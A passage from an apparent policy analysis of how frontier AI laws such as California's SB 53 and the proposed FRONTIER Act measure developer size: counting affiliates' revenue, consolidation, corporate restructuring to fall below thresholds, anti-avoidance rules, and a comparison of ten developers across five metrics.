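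#### Microsoft and OpenAI

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the whole board, so it controls OpenAI under any test based on who appoints the board. Microsoft accounts for its stake as an investment and does not add OpenAI's revenue to its own.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has probably dropped below 25%. OpenAI announced a funding round of about $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, its stake would have fallen to about 23%. Under an EU-style test, a 26% stake would add $73 billion of Microsoft's revenue, which was about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, to OpenAI's figure, while a 24% stake would add nothing.

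A bank-style control test could still add Microsoft's figures to OpenAI's if Microsoft's shares carry votes, because OpenAI spends so much on Microsoft's cloud. Control would also add OpenAI's research spending to Microsoft's total if Microsoft trains a frontier model of its own.

#### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic's amended IPO filing projects that Amazon will hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both hold non-voting Class N shares. Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.8% if it converted them all, but an ownership cap that Amazon has chosen not to waive currently prevents this.

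The founders keep control through a different class of shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that a company called Founder LLC is projected to have 50.1% of the votes. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through that class, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust taking over once enough of them leave. Neither Founder LLC nor the trust is an operating business with large sales, so adding either one's sales to Anthropic's would change little.

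Neither Amazon nor Google reaches any numerical threshold in the table. Their combined 28.4% exceeds 25%, but the EU test adds investors' stakes together only if the investors are linked to each other, and Amazon and Google are not. Amazon will own 33.9% of the Class N shares and Google 31.6%, but the bank rule's 25% threshold does not apply because it covers only voting classes. Even after full conversion, Amazon would be below the one-third threshold for total equity.

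The stakes' lack of ordinary voting rights matters more than their size. If Amazon's 14.7% carried ordinary votes, the Federal Reserve's presumption would apply once Amazon's business with Anthropic reached 5% of Anthropic's expenses. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express, so its operating costs were about $17 billion, and 5% of that is about $0.85 billion. Anthropic spent more than ten times that amount on computing in the same period, and Amazon is one of its main suppliers. A legislature concerned about a supplier's influence over a developer would have to look at contracts as well as shares.

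Counting the revenue of minority investors would not change whether Anthropic or OpenAI is covered today, since each has more than $500 million in revenue of its own. In 2025, however, Anthropic's revenue for the previous year was below California's threshold, and counting Amazon's or Google's revenue would have put it above.

The majority test, supplemented by the right to appoint most of the board, seems the best of these for a safety law. A developer can apply it without a lawyer's opinion on who has influence. Its main weakness is that it ignores large minority investors, but a test based on research spending makes up for much of that, because the developer's own spending already includes the money and chips that investors supply.

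### Sales inside a group

Once a regulator knows which companies belong together, it has to add their figures without counting the same money twice. Suppose a laboratory sells $150 million of model access directly to customers and another $200 million to a sister company, which resells that access for $300 million. The sister company has no other business.

| | Laboratory | Sister company | Simple sum | Consolidated |
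|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to outside customers | 150 | 300 | 450 | 450 |
| Laboratory's sales to its sister | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| **Revenue** | **350** | **300** | **650** | **450** |

Outside customers paid the group $450 million, which is its consolidated revenue. A simple sum gives $650 million because it counts the $200 million twice, once as the laboratory's revenue and again as part of the price that customers pay the sister company. In California, the laboratory would be covered under the simple sum but exempt under the consolidated figure.

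Consolidated accounts present a parent and its subsidiaries as one company. Accountants add the companies' figures line by line, then cancel sales between them, because a company can't earn revenue by selling to itself. SB 53 counts the revenue that a developer and its affiliates "collectively had", which fits a consolidated figure better than a simple sum, but the statute doesn't explicitly require cancelling internal sales. The EU's merger rules do, and a frontier AI law could add the same requirement in one sentence.

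DeepMind's British company reported revenue of £826 million for 2020, over $1 billion at the time, almost all of it from research services to other Alphabet companies. A $500 million revenue test applied to that company alone would have covered it, even though it sold almost nothing to the public. Alphabet's consolidated accounts exclude these internal payments.

Spending needs the same treatment. Suppose a laboratory spends $350 million on staff and outside suppliers over three years, and pays a sister company $400 million to use chips that cost the sister $300 million to provide. Adding the two companies' spending gives $1.05 billion, which is above the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but the group paid outsiders only $650 million.

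A weakness of consolidation is that it removes the sister company's profit along with the double counting. An independent laboratory that rented the same chips for $400 million would report $750 million, which is $100 million more than the group's laboratory reports for identical research. Pricing every developer's chip-hours at a published market rate, as the method for compute spending does, would remove the difference.

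Some groups have no consolidated accounts because a person such as Liang or Musk controls the companies and doesn't publish combined accounts for them. A regulator would have to ask each company for its figures and its sales to the others, then subtract those sales. Accountants include all of a partly owned subsidiary's revenue even if the parent owns only 60%, and a safety law should do the same, because a parent with a majority of the votes can direct the whole company.

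### Small laboratories with rich parents

Counting affiliates' revenue can impose heavy duties on a small team because its owner is rich. A drug company with $40 billion in sales might own a laboratory with thirty staff and no revenue. Under SB 53, that laboratory has the same duties as the developers of the most widely used models.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because only frontier developers face the size test. A training run of 10^26 operations normally costs well over $100 million, so the thirty-person developer has had access to a great deal of money, and its corporate group can also pay for a safety framework. If a revenue threshold is meant to spare companies that can't afford the duties, the parent's revenue is the right figure.

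Adding a parent company's spending to a laboratory's is harder to defend when the parent's spending is unrelated to the laboratory. Under the FRONTIER Act, all of an affiliate's spending on AI development counts. If a bank that had spent $900 million over three years on fraud detection bought a laboratory that had spent $150 million, the combined $1.05 billion would make the laboratory large, even though its models would be no more capable than before. Congress could avoid this by counting an affiliate's spending only when it is for general-purpose models or for chips, data and staff that the laboratory also uses.

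A parent may also refuse to pay for its laboratory's compliance, even though it has the money. The laboratory would then lack the funds to meet its duties, and the parent would not be bound by them.

### Investment funds

Under SB 53's wording, companies controlled by the same investment fund are affiliates. Suppose a private equity fund owns 60% of a laboratory with $40 million in revenue and 55% of a supermarket chain with $3 billion. The laboratory then counts as having $3.04 billion in revenue. The supermarket chain gets no new duties, because it has never trained a frontier model. But its sales are very weak evidence about the laboratory, and the fund may be unable to move money between the two companies because they have different co-owners and lenders.

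In 2020, the US government offered forgivable pandemic loans, generally to companies with up to 500 employees, including those of their affiliates. Under the Small Business Administration's rules, a minority investor that could block board decisions might count as controlling a company. A start-up with 40 employees could then have to count the staff of every other company in its investor's portfolio. The agency allowed investors to avoid this by permanently giving up their blocking rights.

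A majority test would spare most start-ups with venture investors, who usually buy minority stakes, as many funds have in Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* cites an estimate of more than $14 billion for the stake of Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Yet Anthropic's prospectus discloses only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders and does not individually name venture investors with less than 5%.

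Buyout funds need a separate rule because they take majority stakes. The EU definition exempts venture capital companies and institutional investors that hold up to 50% of a company, which doesn't help a laboratory with a majority owner. A better rule would count only companies in the same consolidated accounts. Under US accounting rules, an investment fund normally reports its portfolio companies at market value instead of consolidating them, so this rule would leave out a supermarket owned by the same fund as the laboratory. The rule would also have to include companies under one person's control, or it would miss the link between High-Flyer and DeepSeek. It should also count any portfolio company that supplies the laboratory with chips, money or researchers, since that support is the reason for counting affiliates together.

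### Who owes the duties

Affiliates' figures count toward the total, but the duties fall on the frontier developer, the company that trained the model or started training it. In California, that company publishes the framework and pays any penalty. The FRONTIER Act likewise makes that company responsible for the framework, the yearly audit and the registration. A parent that has never trained a frontier model has none of these duties, even if its revenue is the only reason its subsidiary is covered.

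Europe's Digital Markets Act takes the opposite approach and puts its duties on the whole group, so the gatekeeper for TikTok is its parent, ByteDance. Fines depend on the group's worldwide turnover, so a subsidiary's lack of money does not limit them. An American law could get much of the same effect by making a controlling parent liable for penalties that its subsidiary can't pay.

When two companies in one group have each trained a frontier model, both are developers and each uses the group's total. If each has spent $600 million over three years and the group has more than $50 million in revenue, both count as having spent $1.2 billion and are large developers. Each then needs a framework and an audit. The bill doesn't address whether they could share one, although a single document would probably be clearer for the public if the same safety team works on both models.

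It may be unclear which company in a group "has trained" a model. One may employ the researchers, another may own the chips, and a third may hold the finished weights. Groups do this for tax and legal reasons unrelated to AI law, though they could also do it to escape a statute's duties. A statute could require the group to name one responsible company, and treat the top parent as the developer if it names none.

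The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates when measuring a developer's size, but not when judging whether its auditor is independent. The conflict-of-interest rule for auditors covers the developer and the audit firm, but not the developer's parent or sister companies. A developer could therefore hire an audit firm owned by its parent, as long as the developer itself holds no shares in the firm. Adding "or its affiliates" to the rule would close this gap, once the definition of an affiliate includes direct control.

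## How a company could restructure to fall below a line

Adding affiliates' figures together stops a company from escaping a size test by moving its business into a subsidiary. It does not stop a company from selling part of its business, or from writing its contracts so that another party holds the revenue or the chips. How well such a move works, and what the company gives up by making it, depend mostly on the size metric.

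### One developer in five structures

Suppose a developer has $700 million of revenue and $1.5 billion of research spending a year, and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. It could split into a laboratory, which keeps the researchers, chips and models, and a sales company, which trains nothing and pays the laboratory a licence fee of $100 million a year. Or it could split into two laboratories, each with half the sales and half the research, and each training its own frontier model.

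The table shows which companies each of three size tests would cover once each structure has lasted three years. The research clause uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion a year. For the FRONTIER Act, the first figure is revenue over 36 months and the second is AI development spending. The table assumes the bill's definition of an affiliate includes directly owned companies.

| Structure | SB 53 | Research clause | FRONTIER Act, "large" tier |
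|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Covers it: $700 million | Covers it: $1.5 billion | Covers it: $2.1 billion, $4.5 billion |
| Laboratory and sales company, one owner | Covers the laboratory: $700 million with its affiliate | Covers the laboratory: $1.5 billion | Covers the laboratory: $2.1 billion, $4.5 billion |
| Laboratory and sales company, separate owners | Covers neither: the laboratory has $100 million | Covers the laboratory: $1.5 billion | Covers the laboratory: $300 million, $4.5 billion |
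| Two laboratories, one owner | Covers both: $700 million together | Covers neither: $750 million each | Covers both: $2.1 billion, $4.5 billion |
| Two laboratories, separate owners | Covers neither: $350 million each | Covers neither: $750 million each | Covers both: $1.05 billion, $2.25 billion each |

Under SB 53, the first split does not remove the heavier duties while one owner controls both companies, because the licence fee is an internal sale and the group still has $700 million of outside revenue. Once independent owners buy the sales company, neither company owes those duties, because the laboratory has too little revenue and the sales company has never trained a model. Customers still use the same model, and the laboratory must still meet basic transparency requirements and report incidents.

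If the developer has many shareholders and none of them dominates, it could give them shares in the sales company directly instead of finding a buyer. The same people would then own both companies, but no one would control both. California could reply that the laboratory controls the sales company by contract, since it can withdraw the only product the company sells. A court would probably start from the securities definition of control, which includes control by contract. The outcome would depend on the licence, and a long one that the laboratory can't easily cancel would favour the developer.

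Restructuring can also take a company below a revenue line quickly. If the split and the sale both happen on 30 June, the laboratory's revenue for that year is $400 million, made up of $350 million from before the sale and $50 million in licence fees, so it is below California's line from the following January. If they happen on 30 September, its revenue for the year is $550 million and it stays covered for one more year.

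The sale makes no difference to a test based only on research spending. The laboratory also remains large under the FRONTIER Act, but it could leave that tier by reducing its revenue to the Act's floor of $50 million over 36 months, or about $17 million a year. Instead of paying a licence fee, the sales company could buy shares in the laboratory or lend it money, neither of which counts as revenue. The laboratory would then be outside the "large" tier while spending $4.5 billion on AI over three years.

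A developer could also split its research between laboratories. The sample research clause applies to "an individual or entity" and doesn't mention affiliates, so read literally it wouldn't cover two laboratories that each spend $750 million a year, even if one person owned both. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration, and elsewhere they allow for regulating closely related groups of companies. The FRONTIER Act's line is much lower in yearly terms, so two independent laboratories would both still be above it. The developer would have to split into five, each spending $900 million over 36 months, for all of them to fall below it.

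A newly formed laboratory has another advantage because none of these tests has a clause that counts its predecessor's figures toward its own. If one of the two independent laboratories is a new company that spends $62.5 million a month, it would take 16 months to reach the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion, even if its staff have worked on frontier models for years. A successor clause would fix this by counting the earlier company's revenue and spending as the new one's.

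A developer can also split the training of a single model between companies. Suppose one laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an independent laboratory then adds another 9 × 10^25. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run together with later modifications, so the second laboratory has a frontier model of 1.8 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier developer. The first laboratory has never crossed the compute threshold, and its spending isn't counted if the two aren't affiliates. Since final training runs are a small part of research spending, a group could keep most of its research in a company that always stops training below the threshold.

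One pending bill applies its revenue test to the AI system instead of the company that trained it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. The bill covers a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The independent sales company in the example would meet that test. The laboratory could avoid the test by licensing the system to two resellers that each earn $350 million from it, or by offering several models that each earn less than $500 million. The test also excludes any model the laboratory never sells.

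### Other routes below a line

A developer has several ways to lower its figures without dividing itself, and they don't all defeat the same metric.

| Route | What it lowers | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A joint venture holds the chips | Compute spending and research spending | Chip-hours used |
| A licence and new hires replace an acquisition | Every figure that the acquired laboratory would have added | The buyer's own revenue and spending |
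| A university does the training | Coverage under New York's law | Coverage under California's law |
| A foreign parent pays for research abroad | Spending under the FRONTIER Act, arguably | Worldwide revenue |
| The developer delays sales | Revenue, and so coverage under the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers | Research spending and valuation |

**Joint ventures.** Suppose four companies, one of them an AI developer, each put $300 million into a joint venture that buys $1.2 billion of chips, so that none has a majority. The developer uses 40% of the chips and pays the venture $90 million a year. Buying that 40% itself would have cost $480 million. Instead, it reports $270 million of fees over three years and argues that its $300 million stake is an investment. The bill counts spending "attributable" to AI development, and a regulator could answer that the stake qualifies, but the bill doesn't settle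 the point. Companies already set up such ventures for ordinary financing reasons. In 2025 Meta moved its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana into a joint venture 80% owned by funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, and Meta leases the site. Counting the chip-hours a developer uses, valued at a published price, would close this route.

**Licences instead of acquisitions.** In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, including two of its founders, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Microsoft didn't buy Inflection, so the two never became affiliates. In the earlier example, a company that has spent $500 million on AI buys a laboratory that has spent $600 million, and their combined $1.1 billion passes the FRONTIER Act's line. If the company instead pays $200 million for a licence and hires the researchers,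 its total is $700 million. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, though it then cleared it. A size test could similarly count the past spending of any laboratory whose models and staff a developer takes over.

A company could try to stay outside the RAISE Act by commissioning a university to train its model. The Act exempts universities engaged in academic research, as well as the Empire AI consortium, a group of New York research institutions that share a computing centre. California has no such exemption, as Morrison Foerster points out, so a developer that sells in both states would gain little. Even in New York, a commissioned training run may not count as academic research. Later fine-tuning also counts towards the total computing power used to train a model, so a company that fine-tunes a university's model would probably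 become a frontier developer itself. The route works best for a company that uses the model exactly as the university delivers it. The version of the Act that Governor Hochul first signed dealt with part of this problem. If a developer transferred all its rights in a frontier model, the recipient took over its status and duties.

**Foreign parents.** The U.S. House of Representatives text counts only development spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". In US law, foreign commerce usually means commerce between the United States and other countries. Suppose a US laboratory spends $250 million a year and its parent in Singapore spends $500 million a year there on the same models. The group spends $2.25 billion over three years, but only $750 million counts if the parent can persuade a court that salaries it pays in Singapore to people who live there are not in US foreign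 commerce. The government would reply that the research feeds a product sold to Americans. Congress could avoid the argument by deleting the phrase from the spending definition, because the bill already covers only developers that operate in interstate or foreign commerce. For revenue tests, a foreign parent mostly makes the figure harder to check.

A laboratory with rich investors can stay below a revenue line by delaying sales. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. The commentary values that laboratory at $32 billion, though it has little more than a short web page to show the public. The commentary credits the FRONTIER Act with closing the loophole, but the act does so only for the basic duties, because the upper tiers keep a revenue floor. A laboratory can also take customers' money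 while it waits. Under US accounting rules, an advance payment becomes revenue only when the developer delivers the service, so a laboratory could take $400 million in deposits for a model it plans to release in two years and report no revenue from them until then.

### Japanese firms and American banks

The closest evidence that firms split to stay under a line comes from Japan, which introduced a value-added tax at 3% in 1989. A firm normally paid 3% of the difference between its sales and its purchases. Firms with taxable sales of up to ¥500 million could use a simplified scheme, which let most of them calculate the tax as if their purchases were 80% of sales.

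A company with sales of ¥900 million and purchases of ¥630 million owed ¥8.1 million under the normal rules. If it split into two companies with sales of ¥450 million each, both could use the simplified scheme and would together owe ¥5.4 million. The split would save ¥2.7 million a year, or 0.3% of sales.

Onji (2009), in *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds*, compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after Japan introduced its value-added tax, and found that they clustered just below the threshold afterward. Onji attributes this to larger firms splitting into smaller, separately incorporated companies. The clustering alone doesn't prove this, since some firms may have held back sales or under-reported them. But firms had a clear incentive to split, and creating a second company was cheap.

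The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put heavier requirements on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and still heavier ones on groups with $50 billion or more. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds*, found that banks just below the lines grew their assets and loans more slowly after the law passed. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, found that banks bunched below the lines, and used the size of the bunching to estimate what the rules cost banks. The estimated cost was substantial, but well below what banks had reported.

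The design of the rules probably explains much of the difference. Dodd-Frank's $50 billion line applied to the consolidated assets of a whole banking group, so splitting one bank into two under the same owner would have gained nothing. To stay below the line, a group had to hold fewer assets, which is expensive. The Japanese scheme assessed each corporation separately. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count affiliates, so a developer would likewise gain little by splitting into companies that one owner still controls. This evidence is much less informative about sales to independent owners.

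### Rules against avoidance

Other areas of law have rules written for this problem. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its platform services to get around the act's numerical thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a company that does this as a gatekeeper. The rule suits a size test because it governs which companies are covered, but it requires the Commission to show that the company split its services to avoid the thresholds.

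The US merger-filing rules go further by requiring officials to disregard any transaction or device used to avoid a filing and to apply the law to the substance of the deal. For example, when Canon bought Toshiba's medical-equipment business in 2016, Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended, and a merger filing would have taken too long. Canon paid about $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share and options to buy the rest, while a newly created company bought the voting shares for about $900. The Justice Department treated the new company as a device for avoiding the filing, and Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle the case in 2019.

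SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have required courts to disregard the separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable. This rule would have applied only if the affiliates had purposely and unreasonably designed their structure to limit or avoid liability, and the structure obstructed penalties, damages or court orders. It would have helped the state collect from a developer that put its models in a company with no assets, but it would not have changed which developers the bill covered.

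Veil piercing, a doctrine that lets a court make a company's owners pay its debts, has the same limitation. California courts ask whether the company and its owner are so intertwined that they have no separate existence, and whether treating them as separate would produce an unfair result. Using the doctrine to add two companies' revenue together would extend it considerably, and it would be almost no use against a sales company with independent owners, because it depends on ownership.

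The integrated-enterprise test in employment law suits a size threshold much better. American anti-discrimination law generally covers employers with at least 15 workers, so courts often have to decide whether to count two companies' workers together. They look at four things:

- whether the companies' operations are interrelated
- whether they have common management
- whether one office controls labour relations for both
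- whether they have common ownership or financial control

No single factor decides the outcome of this test. Two laboratories that share an owner, a chief executive and a computing cluster would very likely count as one. The test could therefore fix the sample research clause, which doesn't mention affiliates, but a legislature would do better to write it into the statute than to rely on a court to apply it.

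Under British value-added tax law, if several people run what is really one business, the tax authority can direct that they count as a single taxpayer. It looks at the financial, economic and organisational links between them and doesn't have to show that they separated to save tax, which would be hard to prove. A similar rule for AI could let a regulator combine a laboratory with a company that sells only that laboratory's models, whoever owns that company.

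None of the American AI laws in force has a general rule of this kind. SB 53 relies on its affiliate clause. Morrison Foerster describes no such rule in the amended RAISE Act. New York's regulator could probably use its rule-making power to demand information about a restructuring, but its power to extend the law to a developer whose own revenue is below the statutory line is less clear. Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no such rule in its summary of the FRONTIER Act either. Representative Jayapal's charter framework comes closest in one respect, because it would ban interlocking boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework doesn't explain how these restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures.

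### Would an attempt be obvious?

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion by so few firms to be obvious, and they are probably right about a laboratory that splits in two. If a developer with $1.5 billion of research spending became two equal companies in the same building, its employees, investors and cloud suppliers would know, and journalists would report it within days. If the developer instead sold its sales company, the sale would be just as visible, but its purpose would be less clear. Developers already sell through cloud companies, share revenue with them and renegotiate the terms. A laboratory could say, perhaps truthfully, that it wants to concentrate on research and that a partner is better at selling. To enforce an anti-avoidance rule based on purpose, a regulator would then need internal emails or testimony, which the FRONTIER Act's new office would have no power to demand.

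The argument also depends on where the line is. The five or so companies in the "very large" tier get constant attention, but fewer people follow the developers just above $500 million of revenue or $1 billion of spending, which have the most reason to restructure. A laboratory owned by a foreign group, or a private one with a handful of customers, could change its contracts without outsiders noticing.

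Noticing a restructuring doesn't help a regulator that has no rule to apply to it. The Canon deal was public, and although regulators took three years to bring a case, they could rely on a rule against avoidance devices. If a California developer openly sold its sales company to get under $500 million, the attorney general would have to argue that the buyer was still an affiliate. A judge who found that the sale was real and the new owners independent would have little reason to agree.

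### The price of splitting and the price of complying

The nearest published estimates of compliance costs come from other rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that a small listed company would save about $210,000 a year if it no longer needed an outside auditor's report on its financial controls. Together these total less than $1 million in the first year. A frontier safety framework also covers dangerous capabilities, security and outside testing, so $10 million a year is a cautious upper estimate for a developer of the size in the example. Much of that would pay for work that leading laboratories already do voluntarily.

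Splitting a company also costs money. Hewlett-Packard recorded about $1.3 billion of separation costs in the financial year before its 2015 split, just over 1% of its revenue. At that rate, the example developer would pay about $9 million.

The tax on selling the sales company depends on the licence fee the developer sets. Suppose serving customers costs $300 million a year and selling costs $150 million, which leaves $250 million of the $700 million in revenue. With a $100 million fee, the sales company keeps a yearly profit of $150 million. If a buyer pays ten times that profit, the developer has a gain of up to $1.5 billion. Federal tax at 21% would be $315 million, or $63 million if losses from earlier years offset 80% of the gain, the most the law allows. The developer could instead set the fee at $230 million, which would still leave the laboratory far below California's line. The sales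 company would then earn $20 million and sell for $200 million at the same multiple, and the tax would be between $8 million and $42 million.

The cheaper version therefore has a one-time cost of about $17 million to $51 million, including separation costs. The split pays for itself in two to five years if complying costs $10 million a year, but takes at least 17 years to do so if complying costs $1 million a year. The laboratory also loses direct contact with its customers, whose use of a model shows it what to improve. Few developers would accept that to avoid publishing a framework, and a new reseller contract would get the same result for little more than legal fees.

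Splitting a company to avoid a research test costs far more. Two independent laboratories with $750 million each would have to repeat some of each other's experiments, and neither could afford as large a training run as the undivided company could. Duplicating a tenth of the work would waste $150 million a year, 15 times the upper estimate of compliance costs.

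## The five metrics applied to the same companies, alone and combined

A company considers restructuring only if it is close to a threshold, and the best-known AI developers are far from most of the thresholds discussed so far. The choice of metric matters more for a second group, which includes national champions, newly listed Chinese companies and well-funded laboratories with no products to sell. The tables below compare the two groups.

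### Ten developers, five figures

The letter after each figure shows the kind of evidence behind it: A for audited accounts, C for a company's own statement or unaudited filing, R for a press report or outside estimate, and M for a stock-market price. A blank means no reliable public figure exists.

Alphabet's and Meta's figures come from their annual reports, and MiniMax's come from its 2025 results and Hong Kong listing documents. Anthropic's revenue and spending come from its IPO filing, as analysed by Financial Express and Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's figures are marked C because they come from half-year accounts, which auditors normally review but don't fully audit. OpenAI's spending is Epoch AI's estimate of its research computing alone, so its total research spending was higher.

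| Developer | Revenue | Research spending | Compute spending | Valuation | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $13 billion, 2025 (R) | Over $5 billion, 2024 (R) | Over $5 billion, 2024 (R) | $852 billion, March 2026 (C) | About 4,500, early 2026 (R) |
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion, first half of 2026 (C) | About $5.9 billion on computing alone, first half of 2026 (R) | $8.95 billion, first half of 2026 (C) | $380 billion, February 2026 (C) | Over 2,000, late 2025 (R) |
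| Alphabet | $403 billion, 2025 (A) | $61 billion on all research, 2025 (A) | | About $4 trillion, January 2026 (M) | About 190,000, end of 2025 (C) |
| Meta | $201 billion, 2025 (A) | $57 billion on all research, 2025 (A) | | About $1.7 trillion, end of 2025 (M) | About 79,000, end of 2025 (C) |
| xAI | Over $15 billion with SpaceX, 2025 (R) | | At least $1.3 billion a year, 2024 (R) | $250 billion, February 2026 (R) | Over 10,000 with SpaceX, 2025 (R) |
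| Mistral | Run rate over $400 million, February 2026 (C) | | | €11.7 billion, September 2025 (C) | About 350, 2025 (R) |
| DeepSeek | | | | | Under 200, early 2025 (R) |
| MiniMax | $79 million, 2025 (A) | $253 million, 2025 (A) | $141 million on research alone, before its listing (C) | Over $6 billion, January 2026 (M) | 385, September 2025 (C) |
| Safe Superintelligence | None (C) | | | $32 billion, April 2025 (R) | About 20, 2025 (R) |
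| Thinking Machines | | | | $12 billion, July 2025 (C) | About 30, February 2025 (R) |

Mistral is a French developer. Thinking Machines is an American laboratory that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded in 2025.

Most of the blanks are in the two spending columns, for two reasons. Private laboratories publish almost nothing about what they spend. Alphabet and Meta publish audited research totals, but those totals include phones, advertising software and virtual-reality headsets, and neither company reports how much computing its AI teams use. The clearest computing figures in the table come from Anthropic and MiniMax, which disclosed them to investors only because they were preparing to go public.

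Some blanks matter little, because a size test requires knowing only which side of the line a company is on. Meta spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. If 0.2% of that paid for AI computing, Meta would pass a $100 million line. The xAI figure is a similar bound, based on the company's 2024 statement that its Memphis data centre held 100,000 Nvidia chips. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the lowest rental price in Denain and Wu's range, a year's use of those chips is worth $1.3 billion. That is 13 times the line, so even a large error in the price would not change the result.

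DeepSeek is the hardest company to classify by revenue. In March 2025 it published a calculation that its models could earn $562,027 a day, or about $205 million a year, if it charged every user the full price for R1. It added that its actual revenue was much lower, because it offers much of its service for free and charges less for other models. The figure is therefore an upper limit for early 2025 and is little help in estimating revenue for 2026. A California regulator would have no audited accounts to check and would be unlikely to get any from a private company in Hangzhou.

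Valuation has the fewest blanks among the financial metrics because start-ups like to announce it, but the announced figures are not necessarily accurate. Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion is a headline figure more than a year old, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* qualifies it with "last I heard".

### Where the lines disagree

The next table applies one threshold per metric. The revenue threshold of $500 million comes from the state laws, the research spending threshold of $1 billion a year from Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause, and the valuation threshold from Representative Jayapal. The staff threshold of 250 is the European limit for a medium-sized company.

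The $100 million computing threshold is similar to one in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The blueprint counts only money spent on training AI models in the past year. The table applies the same amount to all AI computing, so its threshold is a little easier to exceed.

The last column is about the model test, which every American frontier law applies before it looks at size.

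| Developer | Revenue | Research | Compute | Valuation | Staff | Trained above 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over | Over | Over | Over | Over | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Over | Over | Over | Over | Over | Almost certainly |
| Alphabet | Over | Over | Over | Over | Over | Almost certainly |
| Meta | Over | Over | Over | Over | Over | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Over | Very likely over | Over | Over | Over | Almost certainly |
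| Mistral | Unclear | Not known | Not known | Over | Over | Not known |
| DeepSeek | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Under | Not with its V3 model; later ones not known |
| MiniMax | Under | Under | Over | Over | Over | Not before its listing |
| Safe Superintelligence | Under | Not known | Not known | Over | Under | Not known |
| Thinking Machines | Probably under | Not known | Not known | Over | Under in 2025 | Not known |

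All five metrics give the same result for the first five developers, and most of those figures could be wrong by a factor of five without moving a company across a threshold. For these companies, the choice of metric affects how easily a regulator can prove coverage, but not whether they are covered.

The metrics give different results for the companies below them. Valuation covers at least nine of the ten, headcount seven, compute six, and revenue five. Research spending also covers five, if xAI is on the side of the line where it seems to be. The metrics split most clearly on MiniMax, which is under the revenue and research spending lines and over the other three. Its compute spending is fairly close to the line, so a legislature that set that line at $200 million instead of $100 million might leave it out.

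Mistral's 2026 revenue could fall on either side of California's $500 million line. Its run rate in February 2026 was $400 million, or about $33 million a month. If sales stayed at that level all year, revenue would be about $400 million and Mistral would be below the line in 2027. If sales grew 5% a month after February, revenue would be a little over $500 million, and Mistral's status would depend on exchange rates and on how it books sales through partners.

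Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines pass the valuation threshold, but no one can confirm that they pass any of the others. Both could be over the two spending thresholds. Investors have reportedly put about $3 billion into Safe Superintelligence and $2 billion into Thinking Machines, enough for either to have spent $1 billion in a year, but neither company publishes its spending.

#### What is known about 10^26

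Developers rarely publish how many operations they used to train a model, so the last column is inferred. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that the sponsors' June draft would cover. That draft applied only to companies that had trained a frontier model, which implies that all five have trained one.

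The chip counts support the same conclusion. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours at the middle of Denain and Wu's range, and xAI's 100,000 chips could supply that in about 47 days. At the end of 2025, Anthropic also published a framework for complying with SB 53, a step the law requires only of large frontier developers.

By contrast, spending at two of the Chinese companies suggests training runs below 10^26 operations. DeepSeek put the direct cost of V3 below $6 million. At the prices used earlier for 10^26 operations ($79 million to $562 million), that would buy between 1% and 8% of that number. MiniMax spent about 23% of its $141 million, or $32 million, on final training runs. Even if all of that had gone to one model at the lowest price, the run would have reached about 40% of 10^26 operations. Both companies have since released newer models, whose training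 may have used far more.

Outsiders cannot show that any of the second five companies has trained a frontier model, so under the American laws the disagreement between metrics in this table may not yet affect any company's duties. It will once one of the five trains such a model.

### "And" tests and "or" tests

A legislature that doesn't trust any metric on its own can combine two, and cover either developers that exceed both thresholds or developers that exceed at least one. On the figures above, a law that required a developer to exceed all five thresholds would cover the first five companies and no others that anyone can confirm. If exceeding any one threshold were enough, the law would cover nine companies, and probably DeepSeek too.

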